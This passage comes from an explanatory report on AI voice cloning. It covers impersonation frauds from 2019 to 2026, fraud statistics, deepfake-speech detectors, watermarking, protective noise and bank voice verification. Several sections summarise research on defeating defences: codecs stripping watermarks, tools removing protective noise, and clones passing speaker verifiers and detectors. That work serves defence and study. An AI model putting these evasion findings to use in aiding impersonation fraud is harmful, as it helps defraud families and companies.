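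The listening test included only four speakers from each group, so one or two unusual voices could have produced differences of this size. The test is too small to show that zero-shot cloning in general works worse for queer and transgender people, but it does show that a good average score does not guarantee good results for a particular group.

Software was again an unreliable substitute for listeners. For XTTS, raters scored the queer and transgender speakers 12 points lower than the comparison group, but scores from the embedding network ECAPA-TDNN showed no difference. For Zonos, one network scored the queer and transgender speakers higher, another scored the comparison group higher, and a third showed no difference.

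## Impersonation with cloned voices, 2019 to 2026

Strangers in listening tests usually match a clone to the person it copies. An impostor's success also depends on whom he calls, what he asks for and whether anybody checks. Reported cases go back to 2019. In many of them nobody kept a recording, so the evidence of fraud is often stronger than the evidence that a voice was cloned.

### A British energy firm, 2019

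In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 (about $243,000) sent to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. The executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and he paid. The caller rang twice more, first to claim that the parent company had refunded the money and then to ask for a second payment. The executive refused because no refund had arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

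The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, citing Euler Hermes, the insurer that covered the loss, which did not name the company. Euler Hermes believed the fraudsters had used commercial software to imitate the voice. Its fraud expert had tried such a product on his own voice and found the result convincing, but that shows only that cloning was possible. Investigators identified no suspects, and no recording of the calls has become public.

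The technology of the time also leaves room for doubt. Google's zero-shot clones of 2018 only partly resembled the original speakers, and holding a live conversation in a cloned voice was harder than generating a sentence. The fraudsters may have trained a model on longer recordings of the boss, or one of them may have been a good mimic.

### Political recordings in 2023 and 2024

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Šimečka's party lost, but it is unclear whether the recording changed many votes.

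On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received an automated call that sounded like President Joe Biden and urged them to save their vote for November. Their phones displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

The people responsible admitted that the voice was cloned. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes, for about $1, with software from ElevenLabs. He said Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

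The Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller number. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The regulator also ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover cloned voices. New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was only a straw poll, since the national party had not approved it, and that the message never named Biden. The jury could acquit him on those grounds even if it accepted that the voice was cloned.

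### A school principal in Maryland

In the same month, staff at Pikesville High School near Baltimore received an email with a recording in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish parents. The recording spread quickly on social media. The school district put Eiswert on leave, strangers threatened him, and police guarded his house.

Eiswert said from the beginning that the recording was fake, but the police did not charge anyone until April. By then they had two expert opinions. An analyst working with the FBI found traces of AI-generated speech with background noise added. Hany Farid, who co-wrote the 2025 listening study that used cloned voices of 220 Americans, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. The police also connected the email account to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whom Eiswert had been investigating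 over a payment of school money.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour charge of disrupting a school, accepting that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Nobody lost money, but Eiswert did not return to the school. Experts could examine the fake because it was a file rather than a phone call, but the investigation still took three months.

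### Fake colleagues and fake ministers

Also in early 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues, including the company's chief financial officer. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that the employee had suspected fraud when the first message arrived but dropped his doubts during the call. He then paid HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. His employer, the British engineering firm Arup, later confirmed that the fraud had used fake voices and images. It is impossible to separate the effect of the voices from that of the faces.

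A year later, Italian business leaders received calls from a man who sounded like the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and said he needed money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which the police traced to a Dutch account and froze. Reporters assumed that the callers had cloned Crosetto's voice.

In June 2025 somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. The Washington Post learned of this from a State Department cable. In it, the department said the sender had used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and suggested that the aim was to gain access to information or accounts. US officials told the Associated Press that the attempts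 had failed and were not very sophisticated. The department has released neither the voicemails nor an analysis of them.

The FBI had already warned in May 2025 of similar text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior officials. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists that alert under government impersonation. This category accounted for about 32,000 complaints and $798 million in losses in 2025, most of which may not have involved a cloned voice.

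### Calls to families

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000. Before paying anything, DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe on a skiing trip. That June she told a US Senate committee that she had never doubted the voice. No one has confirmed from a recording that it was a clone.

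Arshad reports that one morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California. He claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter did not appear at the grocery store where he had promised to release her, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

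Her account is detailed, and there is no reason to doubt that the fraud happened. The evidence for cloning is that she recognized a panicking voice, which she heard briefly while a stranger shouted instructions. Arshad describes the call as a case of cloning, but local police were still investigating in October 2026.

TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* has an even more uncertain example, from September 2026. A man wrote on X that someone had called as his wife and asked for a credit card number to pay for petrol, while his wife was at home with him. The voice sounded right to him, but the rhythm of the speech was strange. He thought the caller answered too quickly to be an AI, so he suspected a real person using a voice-changing filter. He did not record the call, and TechRadar does not claim to know whether it involved AI.

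### The $129 million indictment of 2026

Prosecutors in New York described much larger losses than those in these family cases on 5 November 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges over a fraud against companies around the world. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for what news reports call AI.

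According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. The defendants allegedly told employees that they needed help with a confidential transaction, and used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image in calls. They then allegedly referred the employees to lawyers at large international firms, whom they also impersonated, and the employees wired large sums to accounts that the group controlled.

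ABC News lists losses for six of the victims, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other four are two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food maker. The six losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the total. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* adds that the group approached thousands of companies, so most evidently did not pay.

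Cloned voices are therefore central to the accusation, but no court has tested it. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three defendants between June and September 2026, and the United States is still seeking their extradition. The $129 million is the total for the whole scheme, so it doesn't show how many victims heard a cloned voice, or how many would have paid after a convincing email. Reports of a $400 million fraud of this kind in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

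### What the authorities count

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, or 2.2 percent of all 1,008,597 complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion total. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

Most of this money had little to do with copying the voice of somebody the victim knew. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* give the AI-related losses for particular kinds of fraud, which can be set beside the FBI's totals:

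| | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, so fraud using a boss's cloned voice would often be counted in that category. Calls in the voice of a relative in trouble are counted separately, and iTnews and PPC Land both report losses of a little over $5 million from them, about half a percent of the AI-related losses. Cloned voices can also appear in other kinds of fraud, such as a fake celebrity's advertisement for an investment, so the $5 million is not the total for voice cloning, which the FBI does not publish.

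People over 60 lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is 39 percent, only slightly more than their 37 percent share of all losses in the FBI's report. These figures are not evidence that AI has made older people a special target, though their share might be different for cloned voices alone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tracks the wider category of impostor scams. It received more than 1 million reports of them in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20 percent more than the year before (FTC, 2026). About four in five people who reported one had lost nothing (Quartz, 2026). Headlines about voice cloning often cite such totals, but the totals also include scams by email and text message. Reports of fake government officials rose by 40 percent, partly because of texts about unpaid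 road tolls.

Adding the two agencies' totals would count some cases twice, because the FTC's database also contains reports from other government bodies. The Justice Department (2026) reported action in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants between March and November 2026, but these figures cover scams of every kind.

European figures are no more specific. Europol, the European Union's police agency, described voice cloning in its 2025 assessment of organised crime as a growing tool for fraud and extortion, but did not estimate the number of cases. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, sorts fraudulent payments by the story the victim heard, such as a call from a fake bank or a fake chief executive, so its figures can't show a trend in cloning.

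### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys reach people who never complained to anyone, and their totals are much higher. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. The FTC's total for the same year, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, was less than a quarter of that.

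In the survey, 12 percent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, over five times the share in the FBI's complaints. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and the category includes images, video and text. The two percentages also cover different sets of scams, since people are more likely to report some scams to the FBI than others.

In 2023, McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed roughly 7,000 adults in seven countries, and one in ten said they had personally encountered a voice-cloning scam. If that figure were accurate, scammers would have targeted many millions of people in those countries with cloned voices when good cloning systems had only just appeared. Some respondents had probably received an ordinary scam call and assumed the voice was artificial.

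Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Articles on voice cloning often repeat a 2024 projection by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could raise US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That figure is based on assumptions about growth and covers all kinds of generative AI. The FBI's count for 2025 is about a fortieth as large. The count is certainly too low, but it doesn't support Deloitte's figure in particular.

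### Why the counts can be too low or too high

Many victims never report a loss. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. Others report the loss without knowing that the voice was artificial, and the FBI warns that its AI figures may be understated for this reason. Companies also have a reason not to report losses, because a public report can embarrass them in front of customers and investors.

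The New York indictment, which concerns a single alleged group, gives a rough idea of the gap. If the $129 million was spread evenly over the 20 months it covers, about $77 million would fall in 2025, more than twice the AI-related business email losses the FBI recorded for that year. Some victims were abroad and might not have complained to the FBI, and others may have chosen a different category or not mentioned AI.

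Errors in the other direction occur when victims misidentify a voice. Even in Tang and Groh's listening test, people sometimes mistook two real speakers with similar voices for the same person. Sobbing, whispering or a bad line makes a caller's voice even harder to identify, and the listener already expects a particular person.

Fake kidnappings also worked before cloning was practical. In 2017 the FBI described a series of them from 2013 to 2015, in which callers played a recording of a screaming woman. It had identified more than 80 victims, with losses of over $87,000. Those parents, too, believed they had heard their own child, so a parent's certainty about a voice today cannot show whether it was cloned.

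A recording would often show whether a voice was cloned, or at least let an expert try to find out. But phones do not usually record calls by default, and people in a panic seldom think to do it. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the robocall and the school recording, which spread as files, than for any of the family cases.

### "Three seconds, 85 percent"

Articles about these calls often warn that three seconds of audio is enough to make a clone with an 85 percent match to the original voice. Arshad repeats this in the Fortune article on the Del Mastro case, citing tests by McAfee and linking to a 2023 post on the company's blog. The claim is therefore more than three years old and comes from a company that sells security software.

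As it circulates, the claim does not define a match. It could be a similarity score from an embedding network, a speaker verifier's confidence, or the share of listeners who accepted the voice. These are very different measures, and the meaning of a similarity score of 0.85 would also depend on the network. On the network that Seed-TTS-eval uses, even two real recordings of the same person usually score lower than that.

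Only a listening test could show that clones fool 85 percent of people, as many readers probably assume they do. The claim that three seconds of audio is enough is better supported. Several current systems work from a clip that short, though a longer one usually gives a closer copy.

### What cheap cloning changes

Most of these frauds are older than voice cloning. The Justice Department's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* describes a call centre in the Dominican Republic that persuaded elderly Americans that a grandchild or other close relative was in trouble and needed money. Its more than 400 victims, whose average age was 84, lost over $5 million. That is about as much as the FBI recorded in losses in a year from all calls that used a relative's cloned voice. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* describes a similar case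 with losses of $21 million.

Cloning makes a good imitation cheap and quick. A fraudster once had to find someone with a suitable voice and accent, or hope that crying would disguise the difference. Carpenter needed about a dollar and less than 20 minutes to imitate a president. Many systems can also make a voice speak a language that is not in the clip, so a fraudster's own accent is less likely to give him away.

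Cloning also widens the choice of people to impersonate. Executives and politicians have hours of speech online, and many other people have posted at least a short video. In the old grandparent fraud, the caller posed as a grandson without imitating a particular person's voice, but a caller with a cloned voice can pose as someone the victim speaks to every week. This takes some research on each victim, so it is less suited to calling thousands of households at random.

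The largest change may be to trust. Before cloning, hearing a colleague's voice was a reasonable way to check a suspicious email, and the Arup employee relied on it. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice is similar in timbre to that of someone they know. Her research on persuasion and consumer choice supports the idea but does not measure how many more people pay a fraudster who uses a clone. No study has yet compared the same scam with and without a cloned voice on real victims, which would be hard to do ethically.

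Criminals with a cloned voice still need a believable reason for the payment, a way to keep the victim from checking with others, and bank accounts that can receive the money before anybody blocks it. The defendants in New York allegedly had accounts all over the world and invented a legal team. The FBI's figures for business email compromise suggest that criminals can steal a great deal without AI. Even if the true AI-related losses were ten times the $30 million the FBI recorded, nine-tenths of the $3 billion in total losses would have come from fraud without AI.

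An independent check can also expose a clone. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received a call about a secret acquisition from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive noticed something mechanical in the intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Del Mastro's ordeal ended when she rang her daughter. The FTC, as quoted by WBHM, warns "Don't trust the voice" and advises contacting the person who supposedly called. Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word beforehand.

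### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that software can copy a voice, anyone caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

In April 2023, a political opponent published two recordings in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan called both recordings fabricated. The magazine Rest of World had independent experts examine them. The experts could not agree on whether the first was genuine, partly because of its poor quality, but all judged the second authentic.

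Lawyers have tried the same argument in court. In 2023 the family of a man who had died in a Tesla wanted to question Elon Musk about remarks he had made on stage in 2016 about the safety of the car's driver assistance. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and was a frequent target of deepfakes, so the video of them might not be real. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling", because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for public statements. Musk had spoken in front of an audience, which made the argument easier to reject than it would be for a private phone call with no such witnesses.

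The tactic's success rate is uncertain. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments did not cover audio-only recordings, which offer less to check than a video and are now easier to fake.

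Voice cloning also makes honest denials harder to believe. Eiswert truthfully denied that the Pikesville recording was real, but a guilty man would have said the same thing, and for three months many people who had heard the recording did not believe him.

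## Detecting, marking and blocking cloned speech, 2019 to 2026

The investigation of the Pikesville recording took three months, but software can classify a recording as real or cloned in seconds. Developers have also built tools that mark cloned speech as it is generated, make recordings harder to clone, or stop cloned voices from gaining access to bank accounts. Some of these defences are almost perfect in the laboratory, but all of them work less well outside it.

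### What detectors learn

A detector is a network that learns from many genuine and artificial recordings, then gives each new recording a score for how artificial it seems. Many current detectors build on a large speech model that has learned the general structure of speech from unlabelled audio. A smaller network turns that model's output into the score. The score comes without an explanation, which makes it harder to defend in court.

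In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of three detectors to particular moments in a recording. Their method starts from an average of genuine speech, moves gradually towards the recording, and adds up how much each 20-millisecond slice pushes the score towards "fake". Three researchers then listened to the decisive moments in 100 recordings and described what they heard.

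The detectors had similar equal error rates (EERs), between 4.0 and 5.3 percent, but relied on different cues. AASIST reacted mostly to pauses, especially unusually clean silence and sudden changes in background noise. CA-MHFA picked out brief flaws inside words, such as a robotic vowel or an odd "s". SLS responded to words that ended without a natural echo and to missing frequency bands. All of them tended to treat a natural breath as evidence of a human speaker.

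To check these descriptions, Staněk and colleagues masked one kind of evidence at a time inside the networks. Masking the pauses hardly affected CA-MHFA, but it shifted AASIST's scores so far that its old threshold became useless. Despite the differences in the evidence the detectors used, combining them lowered the EER only to 3.77 percent. They shared the weakness of treating damage from heavy compression in genuine recordings as a sign of synthesis.

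Speech enhancement software can also cause detectors to mistake genuine speech for fake. *AUDDT* (2025) tested a standard detector on many collections of recordings, and the detector flagged as fake 82 percent of genuine speech that had passed through such software. Phones and meeting apps often use it to suppress noise. As more real speech passes through neural networks on its way to the listener, traces of a neural network become weaker evidence that a voice is artificial.

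### The ASVspoof challenges

Researchers compare detectors in a series of public challenges called ASVspoof, which began in 2015. The 2019 edition was the first with fakes from deep neural networks, and the 2021 edition added phone transmission and compression. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which 53 teams entered.

The main test has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 artificial recordings. The genuine ones come from audiobooks that volunteers read on their own equipment, so their sound varies more than in earlier editions. The organisers generated the fakes with 16 methods that the teams had not seen in training. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), an earlier report on the same challenge, gives equal error rates above 29 percent for the organisers' own detectors. The top five entries had rates below 15 percent when teams could use only the supplied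 training data. Teams that could also use large pre-trained speech models did much better, and several reached 3 to 4 percent.

Four of the five best teams in that second group then ran the same detectors on samples from other collections:

| Test recordings | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 13.1 to 25.6% |
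| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6 to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9 to 14.7% |

This drop occurred because the detectors had learned features of one collection that did not carry over to the others. Better cloning cannot explain it, since the fakes from 2015 and 2019 used older technology.

In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) calls fakes from an unfamiliar generator a fundamental problem for detectors. The ASVspoof 5 results suggest that older generators can be unfamiliar too. For teams restricted to the supplied training data, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, which joins recorded fragments as commercial systems did before WaveNet. The easiest came from two recent zero-shot systems. For teams with pre-trained models, the hardest fakes came from YourTTS, the open cloning system of 2021.

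An EER also makes a detector look easier to use than it is. Researchers calculate it at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which they can find only because they know the right answers. A phone company has to choose its threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues tested the entry that best separated genuine from artificial speech among teams using pre-trained models. At the threshold the organisers had set in advance, it did no better than giving every recording the same answer. A simple rescaling of its scores fixed most of the problem, but users will know to rescale only if they check for the problem.

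### Calls, meetings and recordings from the web

Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *RTCFake* that sending artificial speech through a real communication service makes it harder to detect. They played genuine and artificial speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived at the other end. A detector trained on the original files had an EER of 5.42 percent on similar files and an average of 13.79 percent on the transmitted versions, with a range of 6.8 to 20.4 percent across services. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce how the services alter speech, because the services combine noise suppression, compression and repairs for lost data.

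Xue and colleagues used paired recordings from before and after transmission to train a detector to represent each speech sound the same way in both versions. This lowered the average EER on transmitted speech to 6.77 percent and slightly improved performance on the original files.

Recordings from social media produced the worst results. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a new collection of 28 hours of real and fake speech attributed to 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. All 11 had EERs between 40 and about 50 percent on this collection, where guessing would give 50. One detector had an EER of 0.15 percent on ASVspoof 2019, 7.25 percent on English clips from the web and 49.4 percent on the new collection.

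Some of the labels in this collection may be wrong, because Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if the person who posted it said so or if its content clearly did not fit the speaker. Many of the detectors had also been trained only on the 2019 data. But when the researchers retrained one design on eight other collections, its EER on the new recordings never fell below 27 percent, which wrong labels are unlikely to explain fully.

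Detectors built for difficult audio do much better. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used more than 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten systems, including ElevenLabs, Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3, and software added noise, music, echo and compression at random. An older public detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 42.6 percent. The best team reached 5.10 percent, and the fourth-placed team 9.05. The added changes only simulated what happens to audio on real platforms, and the fakes from commercial services used stock voices instead of clones.

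Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test of phone-fraud detection. In it, 80 people in various countries acted out calls to a bank, sometimes as customers and sometimes as fraudsters with artificial voices. With each detector set to flag 1 percent of genuine speech, the best detector overall caught between 76 and 88 percent of the artificial voices, depending on how the sound had entered the phone.

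Adding artificial speech from real phone calls to the training data mattered more than the detector's size. With the fullest training data, a detector with 3.6 million parameters did about as well in most conditions as detectors with more than 300 million. This is encouraging for banks, because recording suitable training calls is easier for them than waiting for a better kind of network.

Courts need a result that a witness can explain. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tests simple measurements that an expert could describe. Statistics on the lowest formant gave nearly the same EER in seven phone and compression conditions, whereas a fuller set of measurements became unreliable on narrowband phone lines. An expert can use this stability to judge which evidence a phone call is likely to preserve, although a stable measurement is not necessarily accurate.

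### What an error rate means when clones are rare

When cloned speech is rare, a detector with an EER of 5 percent raises far more false alarms than it catches clones. At that error rate, it misses 5 percent of clones and flags 5 percent of genuine calls. If 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, a million calls contain 100 clones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine calls, or about 526 for each clone it catches. A flagged call therefore has only a 0.2 percent chance of being a clone.

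The general formula is

false alarms per clone caught = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

where p is the share of calls with a cloned voice, f is the share of genuine calls that the detector flags, and d is the share of clones that it catches. The detectors in the first and third rows below have a 5 percent error rate both ways. The others match Microsoft's less favourable result:

| Share of calls with a clone | Genuine calls flagged | Clones caught | False alarms per clone caught |
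|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 76.3% | 131 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 95% | 5.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 76.3% | 1.3 |

Nobody knows the true share of cloned calls, and 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. But the share matters more than any likely improvement in the detector. A phone company that screened every call would bother hundreds of honest callers for each impostor. A bank that checks only large transfers to new accounts is screening calls that are much more likely to be cloned, so the same detector could be useful there. People who rely on their own ears raise far more false alarms than the detector does. Listeners in the studies of 2023 and 2025 called about a third of genuine voices fake.

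A false alarm does little harm if it leads to one more security question, but it can do a good deal if it cuts off a call to a hospital. For this reason, *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), which presents software that looks for signs of a scam during a call, recommends human or policy-based review over automatic blocking. The developers' English tests used only scripted dialogues with synthetic speech, so the software's error rate on real conversations could be higher.

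### Marks in the sound

Watermarking avoids much of the guesswork of looking for flaws in a cloned voice. The developer adds a faint signal to everything a speech generator produces, and matching software later checks for that signal.

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a system from Meta. One network receives a recording s and produces a mark δ of the same length, and the software adds the two:

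marked recording = s + δ

A second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the mark is present in each of the 16,000 samples per second. If the average probability over a recording exceeds 0.5, the software reports a mark. Because the detector works sample by sample, it can also find a few artificial words in the middle of a genuine interview.

The two networks train together. The software removes the mark from random stretches, replaces others with silence or different audio, and applies common edits such as filters, noise and compression. The detector then has to find the stretches that are still marked. Penalties keep the mark inaudible. People do not hear a quiet sound beneath a louder one at a similar frequency, so one penalty makes the mark louder where the speech is louder. Listeners rated marked recordings at 77.1 out of 100 and the originals at 80.5.

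AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. San Roman and colleagues report that it almost always identified the right model among 1,000, even after the audio was edited. A company could use such a label to find out which version of its software had produced a suspicious file.

One comparison tested how well AudioSeal, a watermarking system, and an ordinary detector could distinguish Voicebox speech from human speech. Neither made any errors when the human speech was unaltered, but the ordinary detector became much less accurate when the human speech had passed through a vocoder. Watermarking avoids this problem because a vocoder does not add a watermark to genuine speech.

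This makes false alarms rarer, which is important for large platforms. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that receives a billion recordings a day. Even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, its staff would have to review a million recordings daily.

Google DeepMind's SynthID takes a similar approach. It turns sound into a spectrogram, adds the mark there and converts it back into audio. When DeepMind introduced the audio version in November 2023, it said the mark survived noise, MP3 compression and speed changes. The announcement gave no detection rates, so outsiders could not compare it with AudioSeal.

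### How well the marks survive

AudioSeal's watermark survives ordinary compression much better than it survives neural codecs, which rebuild the sound from a short sequence of codes. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), the detector found the mark in every recording after strong MP3 or AAC compression and raised no false alarms. After one neural codec, it found the mark in 55 to 91 percent of recordings, depending on the setting, and after another it found the mark in none.

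Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, tested several kinds of watermark on 2,620 recordings. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| | Untouched | Ordinary edits (average) | Neural codecs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AudioSeal | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| VoiceMark | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| NeuMark | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. One everyday edit reduced both WavMark and AudioSeal to chance, and the harshest codec did the same to every system except VoiceMark, which scored 0.62.

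A codec keeps the features needed to rebuild the words and the voice and discards the rest, including any mark outside those features. NeuMark therefore puts its mark in the codes, spread across all eight codebooks of a speech codec. But every marked recording has to pass through that codec, which loses some quality even before the mark is added. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making the mark last and keeping the recording close to the original.

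VoiceMark applies the idea to genuine speech. It hides its mark in the codebooks that carry the speaker's voice, so a zero-shot clone of the recording should inherit it. A singer could in principle mark her own recordings and later recognise clones made from them. But the mark would be rather weak evidence, since VoiceMark scores 0.83 even on untouched files.

All of these systems depend on somebody adding the mark. A company that runs a speech generator on its own servers can mark each file before the customer receives it, as some laws now require. The user of a downloadable model controls the whole program, and marking is usually a separate step after the speech is generated. Resemble AI's open model Chatterbox, for example, adds a mark by default, but anyone who has the code can remove that step. An unmarked recording therefore cannot be assumed genuine, though a mark is good evidence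 that a recording is artificial.

### Noise that protects a recording

People can also try to make their own recordings harder to copy. AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023, adds noise to a recording before its owner publishes it. The software chooses noise that makes a speaker encoder compute an embedding similar to somebody else's, but keeps it quiet enough that people still hear the original speaker. A cloning system that relies on that embedding then produces the wrong voice.

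AntiFake reported protecting more than 95 percent of samples, even against systems not used to design its noise. SafeSpeech, from 2025, extends the protection to cases where fraudsters fine-tune a model on someone's recordings instead of using them as a reference clip. It adds noise chosen to keep the model from learning the voice properly.

Protective noise did less well in later tests. *De-AntiFake* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds against attackers who try to remove the noise. Existing clean-up methods removed much of the protection, though the resulting clones were still somewhat worse than clones of unprotected speech. A method the researchers designed for this purpose removed more.

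Someone who publishes a protected recording cannot change its noise later, so a fraudster can wait for a better cloning system or clean-up tool. The noise must also survive whatever compression a website applies. Newer cloning systems may unintentionally make the noise less effective, because developers now train some of them to ignore noise and distortion in the reference clip. No test has yet shown whether that training also defeats protective noise. The method also does nothing for the recordings that most people have already put online.

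### Models that refuse a voice

Developers could also train a cloning model not to copy particular people's voices when given clips of them. Deleting those people's recordings from the training data would not be enough, because a zero-shot system can copy voices that were never in its training data.

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained a version of Voicebox to stop cloning people on a refusal list. Without a reference clip, the original model reads a text in a different voice each time. They trained a copy of it to produce these random voices when given a clip of a listed person, and to clone everyone else as before. The copy no longer reproduced the listed speakers consistently, and its clones of other people were only slightly less similar to the speakers' real voices than before.

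The method requires recordings of everyone on the list, and the developer has to train the model again when more people ask to join. It cannot reliably distinguish a listed speaker from someone with a very similar voice, and the developer cannot apply it to models that people have already downloaded. It would give a company that runs its own service some protection if a user got past the other checks.

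### Voice checks at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves on the phone by voice. A speaker verifier compares the caller's voice with a stored embedding of the customer's voice and lets close matches through.

A good clone is also likely to pass a speaker verifier. Developers train verifiers to tell real people apart, not to reject artificial voices. Developers of cloning systems aim for the same similarity that verifiers measure, and some now use a verifier's score as a reward in training. Tang and Groh expect that an ordinary verifier would accept even some clones that people hear as a different person. Yang and colleagues found that embeddings did not register a loss of accent, so a verifier built on such embeddings would not detect it either.

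Researchers, rather than banks, have published the rates at which voice verifiers accept cloned speech. In *"Hello, It's Me"* (2021), Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested verifiers with clones made using Google's 2018 voice-cloning design. The clones passed Microsoft's Azure verifier about 30 percent of the time and the WeChat and Amazon Alexa verifiers about 63 percent of the time, although the design's developers had thought its copies too poor to pass for the real speaker.

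Two years later, Kassis and Hengartner at the University of Waterloo adapted voice clones to get past systems that combined a verifier with a detector for artificial speech. The clones fooled the weaker systems in up to 99 percent of cases within six attempts. A single four-second attempt against Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, worked 10 percent of the time, and the success rate exceeded 40 percent within half a minute.

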